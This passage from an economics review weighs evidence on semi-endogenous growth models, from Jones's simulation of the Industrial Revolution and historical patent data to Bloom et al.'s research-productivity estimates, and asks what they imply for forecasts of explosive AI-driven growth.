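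Kremer's simple loop cannot produce rising incomes because it assumes that population adjusts at once to better technology. In reality, population growth is limited by how fast people have children. If a growing population keeps speeding up technology, technology eventually improves faster than population can grow, and income per person starts to rise. The feedback from people to ideas could therefore explain the Industrial Revolution without any outside cause, and Jones tested whether it does.

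### Jones's simulation

The simulation starts in 25,000 BC and runs in steps of 25 years. Output is

Y = ε × A × L_Y^(1−α) × T^α

L_Y is the labour that makes goods, T is land, and α is land's share of output, as in Kremer's model. The rest of the workforce looks for ideas, and its size is the research effort in the idea production function. The productivity term ε equals 1 except in bad times, such as wars and famines. A fraction π of output pays innovators, and because workers move to whichever job pays better, π is also the fraction of the workforce looking for ideas. Nothing in the model determines π. Jones interprets it as the strength of property rights, broadly defined to include patents, prizes and royal patronage.

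In Jones's model, mortality falls as consumption rises, and births depend on how people divide their time between work and children. A higher wage makes subsistence easier to afford and makes people richer, both of which raise births, but it also means parents give up more income for each hour they spend on children. Jones chose preferences under which this lost income outweighs the other two effects once wages are high, so births first rise with income and later fall.

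Incomes take off only if new ideas outweigh the shortage of land. This requires the research elasticity, λ/(1−φ), to exceed the land share, α, which is also the condition for population growth to accelerate. Jones used λ = 3/4, φ = 1/2 and a land share of one third, which gives a research elasticity of 1.5, nearly five times the modern US estimate of 0.32. With 0.32 and the same land share, the model just fails the condition. Technology would still improve and population would still grow, but income per person would settle at a Malthusian level and there would be no industrial revolution.

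With Jones's parameters and π fixed at 0.5 percent, income stays nearly flat for thousands of years and then rises sharply at about the right time. So the feedback alone can produce an industrial revolution, but its date depends on the scale constant δ, which nobody can measure and Jones was free to choose. The simulated population is also consistently too large.

Jones then made the simulation match the population figures exactly. For each interval between two estimates, he solved for the π that would produce the recorded growth. Where population fell or barely grew, he set π to zero and lowered ε instead. This procedure has about as many adjustable numbers as data points, so the exact fit is not evidence for the model. It does show how much π and ε must change, in addition to the feedback, to reproduce the recorded growth. In the table, the last column is the product of the first three,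 apart from rounding, and every figure is relative to the period from 25,000 to 10,000 BC.

| Period | Effect of innovators' share of output | Effect of population | Effect of existing ideas | New ideas per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000–10,000 BC | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| AD 0–1000 | 6.9 | 19.1 | 2.0 | 267 |
| 1500–1900 | 38.8 | 38.2 | 2.6 | 3,834 |
| 1900–2000 | 244.7 | 107.8 | 4.2 | 110,467 |

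On a logarithmic scale, the rise in innovators' share accounts for 47 percent of the total increase, population for 40 percent and existing ideas for 12 percent. The share matters even more between the last two periods, when new ideas per year rose 29-fold. It contributed a factor of 6.3 to that rise, and population contributed a factor of 2.8. Holding π at its nineteenth-century value in Jones's model delayed the take-off by more than 300 years.

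The values of π bear little resemblance to the history of property rights, whose growth Jones sees as support for these results. They are zero from 500 BC to AD 600, from 1100 to 1500 and from 1600 to 1700. These periods include the lifetimes of Archimedes and Gutenberg and much of Newton's. The value falls by more than half from the eighteenth century to the nineteenth, then is 12 times higher in the twentieth. Because π captures whatever the rest of the model fails to explain, it also includes errors in the population figures, which come mostly from McEvedy and Jones's atlas.

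The model fits income less well than population in the nineteenth century, the most important period for this test. In the simulation with shocks, income per person grows only 0.08 percent a year from 1800 to 1900 and reaches 603 dollars, whereas Jones's calibration uses a world figure of 948 dollars for 1875 to 1900.

### Schooling and factories

*Population, Technology, and Growth* (Oded Galor and David Weil, 2000) added schooling to the feedback between population and technology. In its model, technology improves faster when there are more people and when those people have more education. While technology changes slowly, parents gain little by educating their children, so only population growth speeds up progress. Once progress is fast enough to make education worthwhile, parents have fewer children and teach them more, which speeds up technology and makes education more worthwhile still.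 *Dynamic General Equilibrium Modeling of Long and Short-Run Historical Events* (Hansen, Ohanian and Ozturk, 2020) describes the trigger as a higher return to human capital, meaning skills and knowledge.

The model reproduces the historical order of events: stagnation, then population and income rising together, then falling births and faster income growth. This result relies on the assumption that rapid change makes education more valuable. Without estimated parameters, the model cannot be used to date the take-off. Jones also notes that technology has no effect on death rates in the model, although the historical transition began with falling mortality.

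Galor and Weil's model is not semi-endogenous either. If schooling and population stay constant, technology in their model keeps growing at a constant rate forever, whereas in a semi-endogenous model growth would fade. A forecaster can therefore accept that larger populations once sped up progress without accepting a φ below 1.

*Malthus to Solow* (Hansen and Prescott 1998, published in a journal in 2002) models a take-off with no feedback from people to ideas. The same good can be made on family farms, which use land, labour and a little capital, or in factories, which use only labour and capital. Productivity in each improves at a constant rate that the model takes as given. At first factories are too unproductive to make a profit. As long as everyone farms, population growth offsets each improvement in farming, so wages and the cost of capital stay constant. Factory methods keep improving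 in the meantime, so factories eventually become profitable. Workers and capital then move into them, land no longer limits output, and incomes rise.

Hansen and Prescott's model fits flat wages before 1800, growing wages afterwards and the falling value of land. US farmland was worth 88 percent of a year's output in 1870 and 9 percent in 1990. But the model assumes the speed of modern growth. Hansen and Prescott set productivity growth at about 0.09 percent a year on farms and 1.2 percent in factories, so factory methods improve about 13 times as fast, even before anyone uses them.

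The assumed farm productivity growth also cannot have applied for long. It supports population growth of 0.3 percent a year, which is about right for England in the centuries before 1800. At that rate, the 8.4 million people whom Hansen and Prescott count in the United Kingdom in 1700 would have descended from a single couple about 5,000 years earlier. Growth must have been slower in the distant past, and the model does not explain why it rose.

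Hansen and colleagues later ran the model on English data from 1245 to 1845. They found that farm productivity peaked around the fifteenth century and then stagnated for some 300 years, which gave factory methods time to catch up. They concluded that the transition could not realistically have come much earlier. However, they could not observe the productivity of factory methods before anyone used them, and they chose that series so that the switch would happen in 1745. The date is therefore an assumption, much as it is in Jones's simulation without shocks.

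### Inventions, coal and institutions

Economic historians often doubt that any aggregate model can explain the timing of the Industrial Revolution. Crafts (1995), in *Exogenous or Endogenous Growth?*, argued that models of purposeful innovation may help explain why British productivity growth rose only slowly. But he considered "macroinventions" (radical breakthroughs without clear precedent) to be shocks from outside the economy. He wrote that growth theory made it easy to identify Britain as more promising than France in the eighteenth century, but could not explain why growth accelerated when it did.

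This objection to the idea production function is weaker than it may seem, because the function describes average results from many researchers, and a handful of breakthroughs in one country can easily come decades early or late. But treating inventions as outside shocks makes it hard to use any date as evidence against the theory.

Harley (2003), in *Growth Theory and Industrial Revolutions in Britain and America*, objected that growth models use a single technology level, which assumes that innovation raises productivity across the whole economy. British innovation was scattered, and productivity rose fast mainly in textiles, iron and engineering. Even at its peak, between 1850 and 1870, steam contributed only about 0.4 percentage points to annual growth of nearly 2.5 percent.

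In simulations by Harley and Crafts, Britain industrialized more because its capitalist farms released workers, whom peasant farms elsewhere kept, than because of its technology. This doesn't contradict a model of the whole world's ideas over many centuries, but it makes British growth in this period a poor source for estimates of λ and φ, since changes in farming and trade affected growth along with invention.

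*What if they gave an industrial revolution and nobody came*, a review of Robert Allen's work, recounts his argument that labour in England was expensive relative to energy and capital, especially in the counties that mined coal. Early steam engines burned so much fuel that they were profitable only where fuel was very cheap. These prices explain well why people adopted the machines in England first. Allen's explanation is compatible with the semi-endogenous model, which predicts how fast a group that shares ideas will advance but not which member will lead.

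Explanations that put institutions first compete at least partly with the one based on ideas. Douglass North and Robert Thomas argued in 1973 that growth began where people could keep the returns from investment and invention. Later versions often emphasize the Glorious Revolution of 1688, which strengthened Parliament against the Crown. If better institutions encourage more people to look for ideas, they raise research effort, as π does in Jones's simulation, and the idea production function can still be right. If they mainly lead people to use known techniques better, productivity rises without new research, and a model that attributes all the growth to ideas will misestimate its parameters.

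*When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025) estimates that English productivity growth began around 1600, almost a century before the Glorious Revolution of 1688. Wages alone can't settle the date, because plague killed so many people that the survivors' wages rose without any new technology. After correcting for changes in population, the researchers found no productivity growth from 1250 to 1600, then growth of 2 percent *per decade* until 1800 and 5 percent per decade from 1810 to 1860. This timing rules out the reforms of 1688 as the first cause of growth, but they could still have contributed to its later acceleration.

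The estimated starting date has changed less between drafts than the growth rates have. The estimate for the first phase of growth fell from 4 percent per decade in the 2021 abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *When Did Growth Begin?* (2021), to 3 percent in the 2023 draft.

Zero growth before 1600 is easier to reconcile with the feedback from people to ideas than the increase that followed. With a land share of one third, Kremer's world population figures imply that technology improved by only about 0.4 percent per decade from 1250 to 1600, which is hard to distinguish from zero using English wages. After 1600 English productivity grew about five times as fast, but world population was on average less than twice as large, so growth proportional to population would have less than doubled. Nineteenth-century growth was also surprisingly fast under Roodman's model. England may have been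 catching up with richer neighbours such as the Netherlands, in which case the increase was partly local. If not, something besides the number of people must have changed.

Part of the answer may be the switch that Hansen and Prescott describe. Bouscasse and colleagues attribute much of the faster output growth during the Industrial Revolution to the falling importance of land, not to faster productivity growth. A fall in land's share would also help a semi-endogenous model with a low research elasticity. With an elasticity of 0.32, the model cannot produce a take-off while land's share is one third, but it can once the share has fallen. Something else would have to reduce land's share first.

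### Four centuries of British patents

Madsen, Ang and Banerjee (2010), in *Four Centuries of British Economic Growth*, tested semi-endogenous and Schumpeterian models on British data from 1620 to 2006. They measured research by patent applications from British residents, and the number of product lines by the size of the labour force. They measured productivity by a combination of wages and land rents before 1830, and by output per person after that. They also allowed population growth to reduce income, with a smaller effect as agriculture's share of the economy fell.

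Their first test looked for cointegration, a stable long-run relation between series that each drift over time. For the semi-endogenous model, they expected exactly one such relation among labour productivity, patents, capital, land and population. They usually found several, and the estimated effect of patents varied greatly between sample periods. For the Schumpeterian model, they expected patents and the labour force to rise together, and they found a stable relation between the two in all six periods.

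The second test related productivity growth over five-year intervals to two measures of research. Patents per worker, the Schumpeterian measure, had a significant positive effect in 14 of 18 regressions. Growth in the number of patents, which Madsen and colleagues took as the semi-endogenous measure, had no significant positive effect in any of the regressions. They concluded that British history supports Schumpeterian theory.

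But the stable relation they found differs from the one the theory requires. If research keeps pace with product lines, a 1 percent larger labour force should come with 1 percent more patents, but they estimate 2.2 to 3.3 percent more. Patents per worker rose for most of three centuries and levelled off only after 1890. A Schumpeterian model can accommodate this, since rising research intensity should raise growth, and labour productivity growth did increase from 0.07 percent a year before 1825 to 1.28 percent between 1825 and 1890. A semi-endogenous model also predicts faster growth, for a time, when research intensity rises.

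The regressions are misspecified as a test of the semi-endogenous model. In that model, the growth rate of technology depends on the *level* of research relative to the level of technology. Only in the long run does technology's growth rate equal the growth rate of research multiplied by the research elasticity. With an elasticity of 0.32, technology growth takes between 22 and 45 years to move halfway to that long-run rate, so patent growth in one five-year interval should have little effect on productivity growth in the next. Patents per worker could have a strong effect even if the semi-endogenous model were true, because the labour force and technology both rose over the four centuries, so dividing patents by the labour force resembles dividing research by a power of technology. A fairer test would include the levels of research and technology separately and estimate φ from the data.

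Patents are also a doubtful measure of research over such a long period. When Madsen and colleagues searched for the most likely break in each series, they found one in 1853 for patents and one in 1884 for patents per worker. Parliament made patents much cheaper in 1852, and again with a law that took effect in 1884. Madsen and colleagues defend patent counts by citing a study that found no shift in the tendency to patent within industries, but the timing of the breaks suggests that changes in the law affected patent counts at least as much as changes in inventive activity did.

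The test is weakest for the Industrial Revolution. In the regressions for 1760 to 1850, patents per worker became significant only after Madsen and colleagues added control variables, which left just ten degrees of freedom. Growth in coal production had no significant effect between 1700 and 1915. Stochastic Trend's *Madsen et al.: Four centuries of British economic growth* (2010) called this surprising but noted that the regression already controls for innovation. If cheap coal worked by encouraging people to invent machines, as Allen's account implies, its effect would appear in the coefficient on patents.

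### How falling birth rates ended the acceleration

The demographic transition, the shift from high death and birth rates to low ones, breaks the Malthusian loop between output and population. Death rates fall first, so population grows faster. Then birth rates fall further than death rates, and population growth slows even though incomes keep rising.

Higher output then no longer increases the supply of labour, so labour is no longer an accumulable input. Each advance still makes the next percentage gain harder to find, but it no longer leads to the additional people who used to make up for that. Growth stops accelerating, and the growth rate approaches the research elasticity times the growth rate of research effort.

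Supporters of semi-endogenous models see this as confirmation because one equation, with the same λ and φ, accounts for both periods. Birth rates fell across much of north-western Europe between about 1870 and 1910, and growth in the leading economies stopped accelerating around the same time. Erdil and Besiroglu read the later slowdown in world output the same way, and their case for explosive growth relies on it. If AI systems can do research, higher output can again pay for more researchers, whose work raises output further.

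However, no growth model predicted the fall in birth rates. Demographers had described it by the 1940s, long before Kremer, Jones, or Galor and Weil built it into their models. Forecasts that extrapolated the loop without it were badly wrong. Von Foerster and colleagues published their hyperbola just before population growth peaked. It implied an infinite population in November 2026, when the world had a little over eight billion people.

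Jones estimated how births respond to income using data that already included the fall in population growth. He fitted three parameters to six pairs of figures for income and population growth. Three pairs were world figures, for 1875 to 1900, the 1960s and the 1980s, and the other three were rough guesses, including one based on the richest countries at the time. Without the later figures and the guess based on rich countries, nothing in his data would have shown that population growth eventually falls. Even with them, simulated population growth peaks in 2025, about 60 years late, and population passes 25 billion around 2100. Hansen and Prescott imposed the historical pattern and wrote that their theory is "silent" about why population growth falls.

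Semi-endogenous models predict that if higher output stops producing more people, growth will stop accelerating. This prediction follows from the same equations that produce the acceleration, and Jones did not need to adjust φ to get it. AI forecasts depend much more on this conditional prediction than on any theory of why parents have fewer children, because the number of AI researchers does not depend on births.

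The transition is still only one event, and other models fit it. In Galor and Weil's model, growth also settles at a steady rate afterward, without requiring φ to be below 1. The match in timing also depends on which population is counted. World population growth kept rising until the 1960s, so if everyone contributed ideas equally, growth in the leading economies should have kept accelerating for another half-century or more. It is reasonable to count only Europe and North America, where most research took place in 1900 and birth rates were already falling. But Kremer's evidence for the acceleration counts the whole world's population, and using one population for the acceleration and another for its end gives the model an extra degree of freedom.

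## Checking the models against growth since 1870

Income per person in the United States has grown about 2 percent a year for 150 years. During the second half of that period, research grew from a small activity into a large one. Jones developed the semi-endogenous model largely to reconcile these two facts.

### More researchers without faster growth

*Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models* (Jones, 1995) compared the number of researchers with the growth the models predicted they would produce. The United States had fewer than 200,000 scientists and engineers in research and development (R&D) in 1950 and almost a million by the late 1980s. Japan had about 120,000 in 1965 and over 400,000 in 1987. In Romer's model, where φ is 1, growth is proportional to the number of researchers unless they duplicate each other's work. Without duplication, the roughly fivefold rise in US researchers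 should have raised growth from 2 percent a year to about 10 percent.

US income per person grew at nearly the same rate from 1880 to 1929 (1.81 percent a year) as from 1950 to 1987 (1.91 percent). These averages are imprecise, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the change in growth runs from a fall of 1.7 percentage points to a rise of 1.9, but Romer's model implies a rise of eight points. TFP growth had no clear trend in the United States or Germany and fell in France and Japan.

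Countries share ideas, so comparing research and growth within one country could mislead. Jones replied that research had grown strongly in all four countries, so adding them together would not help Romer's model. For some other force to have offset the effect of research on growth, it would have had to strengthen exponentially for decades.

This evidence does not rule out the Schumpeterian model, because in that model the extra researchers spread out over more products. If that happened, researchers working on any single product should be as productive as ever. Testing this required data on individual products.

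### Measuring research productivity

Bloom, Jones and colleagues collected such data for *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2017; final version 2020). Erdil and Besiroglu take their elasticity of 0.32 from the final version. Bloom and colleagues define research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of researchers working on it. This ratio is constant for the whole economy in Romer's model and for each product in the Schumpeterian model.

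Firms report their research spending more often than their number of researchers, so Bloom and colleagues divided spending by the average income of men with a university degree. This gives the number of such people the budget could hire. If they had used an ordinary price index instead, a laboratory with the same staff every year would have seemed to expand, because wages rise faster than prices. Its research productivity would then have seemed to fall even if it were constant, as Romer's model assumes.

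For the whole US economy, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures research effort by spending on R&D and on other products that people can copy freely, such as software, books and films. This effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the period 2000–2014, or 4.3 percent a year, while TFP growth fell by a little less than half. Research productivity, which is TFP growth divided by research effort, therefore fell by a factor of 41. Most of that fall comes from the pattern Jones reported in 1995, that research effort had risen greatly without raising growth.

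The case studies add more. The number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years from 1971, a steady 35 percent a year. By 2014 it took 18 times as many researchers to keep up that pace. Other ways of counting the industry's research give factors from 8 to 26. (Intel alone gives 347, but Intel was a tiny firm in 1971, so its own growth says little about chips.)

The table gives the main results from the 2017 version. Where it has two figures, they come from two ways of counting the research. For crops, these are broader and narrower measures of spending, and for diseases, they are publications and clinical trials. The last column applies only where output is a growth rate.

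| What improved | Period | Change in research productivity per year | 1−φ if λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFP, whole US economy | 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 3.4 |
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 0.2 |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | −9.9% or −6.2% | 7.2 or 4.5 |
| Soybean yields | 1969–2009 | −7.3% or −4.4% | 6.3 or 3.8 |
| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | −3.4% or +1.3% | 2.5 or −0.9 |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | −6.1% or −3.3% | 6.8 or 3.7 |
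| New drugs approved | 1970–2015 | −3.5% | – |
| Deaths from all cancers | 1975–2006 | −0.6% or −5.7% | – |
| Deaths from breast cancer | 1975–2006 | −6.1% or −10.1% | – |
| Deaths from heart disease | 1968–2011 | −3.7% or −7.2% | – |
| Sales of listed US firms | three decades | −11.1% | 1.1 |

The decline is not universal. One of the two cotton measures rises, and cancer research became more productive between 1975 and the mid-1980s and less productive after that. Bloom and colleagues suggest that ideas in some fields may get easier to find at first.

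The firm data help address the concern that chips and corn are unusual, but they are rougher, since a firm's sales can grow for many reasons besides research. Bloom and colleagues also dropped decades in which a firm shrank, which could bias the sample toward firms that had just had a lucky decade. When they kept those firms and set all growth below 1 percent to 1 percent, research productivity over three decades fell about eightfold instead of ninefold. Fewer than 5 percent of firms had roughly constant research productivity. Boeing and Hünermund (2020) repeated the analysis for firms in China and Germany and also found a decline.

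These results are a serious problem for the Schumpeterian model, but they don't refute it. Research productivity could fall within every product line while the search for *new* product lines remains just as productive. This explanation would hold only if the number of people searching for new lines had stayed constant while all other research expanded. Bloom and colleagues thought this unlikely, and knew of no growth model with a rising population in which it would happen.

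### How the data give an elasticity of 0.32

In the semi-endogenous model, research productivity falls because technology has advanced. With λ = 1, each 1 percent rise in A lowers it by 1−φ percent, so

1−φ = (yearly fall in research productivity) / (yearly growth of technology)

For the whole economy, research productivity fell about 5.1 percent a year while TFP grew about 1.65 percent, a ratio of 3.1. The research elasticity is the inverse of that ratio, or 0.32. The 2017 version's ratio of 3.4 would make it 0.29.

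For chips the same division is 7/35, or 0.2, and the elasticity is 5. Research productivity fell faster for chips than for the economy, yet returns to chip research diminish much more slowly because it produced much more progress. Taken literally, these elasticities imply that permanently doubling research would raise chip density 32-fold in the long run and economy-wide TFP by only 25 percent. These gains are not directly comparable, since a chip with twice the transistors is not worth twice as much, but a single elasticity clearly hides large differences between technologies.

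When researchers duplicate each other's work, λ is below 1. Of the 5.1 percent, 4.3 percent comes from the growth of effort and about 0.8 percent from the slowdown in TFP growth, and λ multiplies only the 4.3 percent. With λ = 0.5, 1−φ is (2.15 + 0.8)/1.65, or 1.8, and the elasticity, λ/(1−φ), is 0.28. The data therefore determine this ratio fairly well even though they don't determine λ.

### Objections to the estimate

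Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on the paper, questions the word "harder", asking why constant *percentage* growth should be the benchmark. Bloom and colleagues concede that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would be a more accurate title. The wording doesn't affect the elasticity. With 1−φ at 3.1, φ is about −2, so for the economy as a whole even improvements of a fixed absolute size are getting harder to find.

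More damagingly, research spending may be a poor measure of research effort. In a 2022 review, Jones suspects that it leaves out a lot, such as the work of starting a new firm. Most recorded R&D is in manufacturing, which employs less than a tenth of American workers. If spending missed the same share of effort every year, the estimate would not change, because the calculation uses only the growth of effort. But suppose inventors in the 1930s often worked in workshops that reported no research budget, and their successors work in laboratories that do. Recorded effort would then have grown faster than real effort, and the true elasticity would be higher than 0.32. It would also be higher if established firms now spend a larger share of their research budgets on defending their markets.

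Counting foreign research has the opposite effect. Americans use ideas from abroad, and the number of researchers in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has grown faster than in the United States. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2019) checked several such measures in *Online Appendix to “Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?”*. A simple count of US researchers closely tracks their spending series, and the broader international counts imply at least as large a decline in research productivity.

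The graduate wage that Bloom and colleagues divide by may also rise too slowly to represent the cost of a researcher of constant quality, because the average graduate may become less talented as more people go to university. They repeated the calculation with wages growing 1 percentage point faster, which gives an elasticity of 0.40, and with output per person in place of wages, which gives 0.38.

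Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, argue that the average researcher becomes less able as research takes a larger share of the workforce, because the most able people become researchers first. Using earnings data, they estimate that average ability has fallen substantially, and they attribute much of the decline in research productivity to this. The effect is temporary, because the share of people in research can't rise forever.

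Bloom and colleagues argue that their measure of research effort already adjusts for ability, because less able researchers earn less and so add less to research spending. This adjustment works well if pay closely tracks research ability. If it doesn't, the adjustment is incomplete, but adding all of Ekerdt and Wu's effect would still count part of it twice. The table therefore uses illustrative sizes for the part that remains.

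| Assumption | 1−φ | Research elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Published estimate, λ = 1 | 3.1 | 0.32 |
| Duplication, λ = 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.28 |
| Graduate wages grow 1 point faster | 2.5 | 0.40 |
| Output per person replaces wages | 2.6 | 0.38 |
| Real effort grows 1 point slower than recorded (talent, workshops or defensive research) | 2.5 | 0.40 |
| Real effort grows 2 points slower than recorded | 1.9 | 0.53 |
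| Effort grows 0.7 points faster (foreign research) | 3.5 | 0.28 |
| 0.2 points of TFP growth come from better use of workers, not from ideas | 3.5 | 0.28 |

Most of the plausible corrections raise the elasticity, but not enough to reach the values in some other exercises. An elasticity of 1, as in Erdil and Besiroglu's appendix, would mean that real research effort has grown only about 0.85 percent a year since the 1930s, slower than the US population. Kremer's value of 2 is even further from the corrected estimates.

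All of these figures depend on the assumption that research causes the growth. The arithmetic would still give 0.32 if technology had improved 1.65 percent a year for unrelated reasons and research budgets had grown only because a rich country can afford them.

### Where recent US growth came from

The US labour force has grown about 1 percent a year. With an elasticity near a third, that alone would raise income per person by well under 1 percent a year, but income per person actually grew 2 percent a year. To explain the rest, Jones's 2022 review divided growth since 1950 as follows.

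| Source of growth | Percentage points per year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| More schooling | 0.5 | Almost one extra year of school per decade, each raising output per worker 5 to 7 percent |
| More people in work | 0.2 | Employment rose from 55 to 62 percent of the population as women took paid jobs |
| Better allocation of talent | 0.3 | Less discrimination against women and Black Americans |
| Rising research intensity | 0.7 | What remains after the other items |
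| Population growth | 0.3 | Labour force growth of 1 percent times an elasticity of one third |
| Total | 2.0 | |

Population growth accounts for less than a fifth of the total. Schooling can't rise forever, the share of people who work or do research can't exceed 100%, and the allocation of talent can't improve once it is perfect. When these other sources run out, only the 0.3 points from population growth remain.

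The individual numbers are uncertain, as Jones acknowledges. His 0.3 points for better allocation come from one estimate, by Chang-Tai Hsieh and colleagues, while other research finds that resource allocation in US manufacturing has worsened over time. Rising research intensity, the largest item, is calculated as a residual rather than measured directly.

The elasticity of one third is also not quite equivalent to the 0.32 from Bloom and colleagues, because technology multiplies labour alone in Jones's accounting. With labour's share at two thirds, their 0.32 becomes 0.48 in those units. Using 0.48 would raise population's contribution to about 0.5 percentage points and lower research intensity's to about 0.5. Long-run growth would then be half a percent a year rather than a third of a percent, which is still only a quarter of the growth Americans are used to.

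Growth could even stop. Birth rates in most rich countries are too low to prevent eventual population decline. If technology were initially growing 1 percent a year and the number of researchers fell by 0.5 percent a year, technology would never rise more than about 90 percent above its starting level, according to the formula in the working-paper version of Jones's review with 1−φ = 3.1.

None of this has to happen soon. Jones estimates that the world has fewer than 10 million full-time researchers, or one or two per thousand people. Many more people could become researchers as China, India and other countries grow richer. Three times as many researchers would eventually raise incomes by 44 percent, and seven times as many would raise them by 91 percent. Jones estimates that this could add 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points to annual growth for a century. Women made up less than 12 percent of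 US inventors in 2016, so rich countries could also add more researchers.

### Is steady growth a coincidence?

The accounting makes the model harder to defend on historical grounds. If long-run growth is 0.3 percent, the US economy has been growing at about six times its long-run rate and has been far from its balanced growth path. Balanced growth then can't explain why US growth has been so steady.

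The individual sources of growth varied over time. Women's entry into paid work and the decline in discrimination happened mostly after 1950. Schooling rose through most of the twentieth century, then levelled off for people finishing school since the 1990s. Yet income per person grew at nearly the same rate before 1929 as after 1950. Something else must have contributed more in the earlier period and brought the total to about the same level by luck.

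In 1995 Jones had used this kind of argument against other people's models. Investment, schooling and trade had all risen without faster growth, so either they did not affect long-run growth or, "by some astonishing coincidence", their effects had cancelled out. The objection also applies to Jones's own model, though less strongly. In that model a rise in schooling raises growth only for a time, so the temporary effects have to add up to a similar total in each period, whereas in the models he criticised, permanent effects had to cancel.

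The best defence of the models is that steady growth doesn't require a balanced path. If research effort grows at a constant rate, so does technology, whether the additional researchers come from a larger population or a larger share of it. A long rise in research intensity can therefore look like balanced growth for decades. If 1−φ is about 3, the effect of a burst of research on the growth rate also fades within a generation. Growth that starts at 2 percent, with a long-run rate of 1 percent, falls halfway to that rate in 14 years.

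Growth was also less steady than the usual income charts suggest. TFP growth fell by almost half between the 1930s and the early 2000s, and Jones's confidence interval is wide enough to include a change of well over a percentage point in the growth of income per person. Explaining growth that was only roughly steady requires less of a coincidence than explaining perfectly steady growth would.

This defence shows that the model can fit steady growth, but that is only weak evidence for the model, because it would also have fitted a gradual rise or fall in growth. The model's main success over this period is explaining why so much more research did not make growth faster. An exogenous model fits steady growth more easily, since steady growth is one of its assumptions, and a trend fitted to early data forecasts later income very well. But an exogenous model does not explain why the 23-fold rise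 in research failed to speed up growth.

### Does the fastest growth match the fastest population growth?

Erdil and Besiroglu's third historical claim is that the fastest long-run economic growth has roughly matched the fastest population growth, at around 3 percent a year. How well this holds depends on which growth rates one compares.

World population growth peaked at about 2 percent a year in the 1960s. At that rate, with an elasticity of 0.32 and constant research intensity, the model predicts growth of about 1 percent in income per person and 3 percent in total output. With an elasticity of 1, as in Erdil and Besiroglu's appendix, it predicts about 3 and 5 percent. In Lucas's data, world income per person grew 2.2 percent a year from 1950 to 1990, and adding population growth gives total output growth of about 4 percent. The record falls between the two predictions, so it supports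 the claim to within an order of magnitude but can't be used to choose between the elasticities.

Countries that were catching up grew much faster than the supposed 3 percent limit. Jones found that Japan's income per person grew 4 percentage points a year faster in 1950–1987 than in 1900–1929. South Korea and China later had decades of growth above 6 percent, though their populations grew far more slowly. This is consistent with the model because these countries could adopt technology that others had already invented. Japan's growth also followed the pattern expected of catch-up growth, jumping after the war and then gradually declining.

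Excluding these countries is therefore reasonable, but it leaves essentially one history, that of the technological frontier, so the claim compares just one maximum with another. It also discards evidence that an economy can build factories, train workers and reorganise itself fast enough to grow well above 3 percent for decades when it doesn't have to wait for new ideas.

More seriously, the claim fits badly with Jones's accounting. Population growth limits economic growth only once research intensity is constant. In the United States, research effort grew 4.3 percent a year, twice the peak growth rate of world population, because intensity kept rising. If most growth came from sources other than population, the match between the two maximum rates is largely accidental. Someone who accepts the accounting should give this third piece of evidence very little weight.

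### The slowdown in research since 2003

A recent change offers a new test, because research effort itself has begun to grow more slowly. Jones reports these growth rates for the number of full-time researchers:

| Group of countries | Growth per year up to 2003 | Growth per year, 2003–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 3.4% (from 1981) | 2.1% |
| OECD | 4.1% (from 1981) | 2.8% |
| OECD, China and Russia | 3.2% (from 1991) | 3.0% |

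With an elasticity of 0.32, the US figures imply that long-run TFP growth drops from about 1.1 percent a year to 0.7. Bloom and colleagues suggest that slower growth in research may have contributed to the worldwide slowdown in productivity growth.

This is probably not the full explanation, because the timing doesn't fit. Jones dates the US slowdown to around 2003, the same year in which he divides the research figures, but in the model the effect arrives gradually. If TFP growth starts at 1.1 percent, it is still above 0.9 percent in 2018 and completes half of its eventual decline only around 2026. A sharp drop soon after 2003 therefore needs another cause, which may be the end of the productivity boom of 1996 to 2004. The economist Robert Gordon regards that boom as a temporary burst. Bloom and colleagues estimate that TFP growth averaged about the same in 2000–2014 as in the 1980s, so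 there was no drop relative to that decade.

The prediction also depends on how much weight Chinese researchers are given, which Jones leaves open. If they push the frontier forward as much as American researchers do, growth in research effort has hardly slowed, and TFP growth should still be close to 1 percent. If they mostly help China catch up, TFP growth should be nearer 0.9 percent by 2026. Measured TFP growth varies from year to year by much more than a tenth of a percentage point, so it will take decades of data to tell which prediction is right.

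## Comparing the fit with exogenous growth models

If an exogenous growth model, which leaves research out, fits modern growth as well as a semi-endogenous model does, the fit gives little reason to believe the equation that links research to technology, and AI forecasts depend on that equation. (Not entirely, though. Erdil and Besiroglu also derive explosive growth from an exogenous model in which firms can build AI workers as they build machines.)

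### How to compare the two fairly

Both models should be fitted to the same series over the same years. The choice of series matters because US income per person has grown more steadily than US TFP, so a test on income favours a constant trend.

The comparison should also penalize models for each free parameter. A constant trend has two (a starting level and a growth rate), while a semi-endogenous model has four (a starting level, δ, λ and φ) and also needs a data series for research effort.

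Most importantly, researchers should fit each model to early years and score it on later ones. This matters because a straight line and an exponential curve fit US TFP from 1947 to 1983 about equally well, but their forecasts for 2019 are far apart (Philippon 2022, *Additive Growth*).

Semi-endogenous models raise a further problem because their forecasts depend on future research. Supplying the actual research figures is a fair way to test the mechanism, but it gives the model information that the trend forecast doesn't use. Testing whether the model is useful for forecasting would require supplying only what people expected at the time.

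Ha and Howitt (2006), in *Accounting for Trends in Productivity and R&D*, came close to this procedure with US data for 1953–2000. They measured research effort by the number of scientists and engineers doing R&D in five large rich countries. The constant trend had a typical error of 4.67 percent and the semi-endogenous model 4.35 percent. The semi-endogenous model has two more parameters, and whether the smaller error justifies them depends on how heavily extra parameters are penalized. The semi-endogenous model does slightly better by the common and fairly lenient Akaike criterion, while the trend does slightly better by the stricter Bayesian criterion. Both criteria treat the 48 yearly errors as independent, which overstates the evidence because a good or bad year for productivity affects the years after it.

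When Ha and Howitt made each model match productivity exactly in 1953 and 2000, the errors were almost identical, at 5.66 and 5.63 percent. The best-fitting semi-endogenous parameters were then φ = 1 and λ = 0.07. With a λ that low, research has very little effect, so the model is effectively a constant trend.

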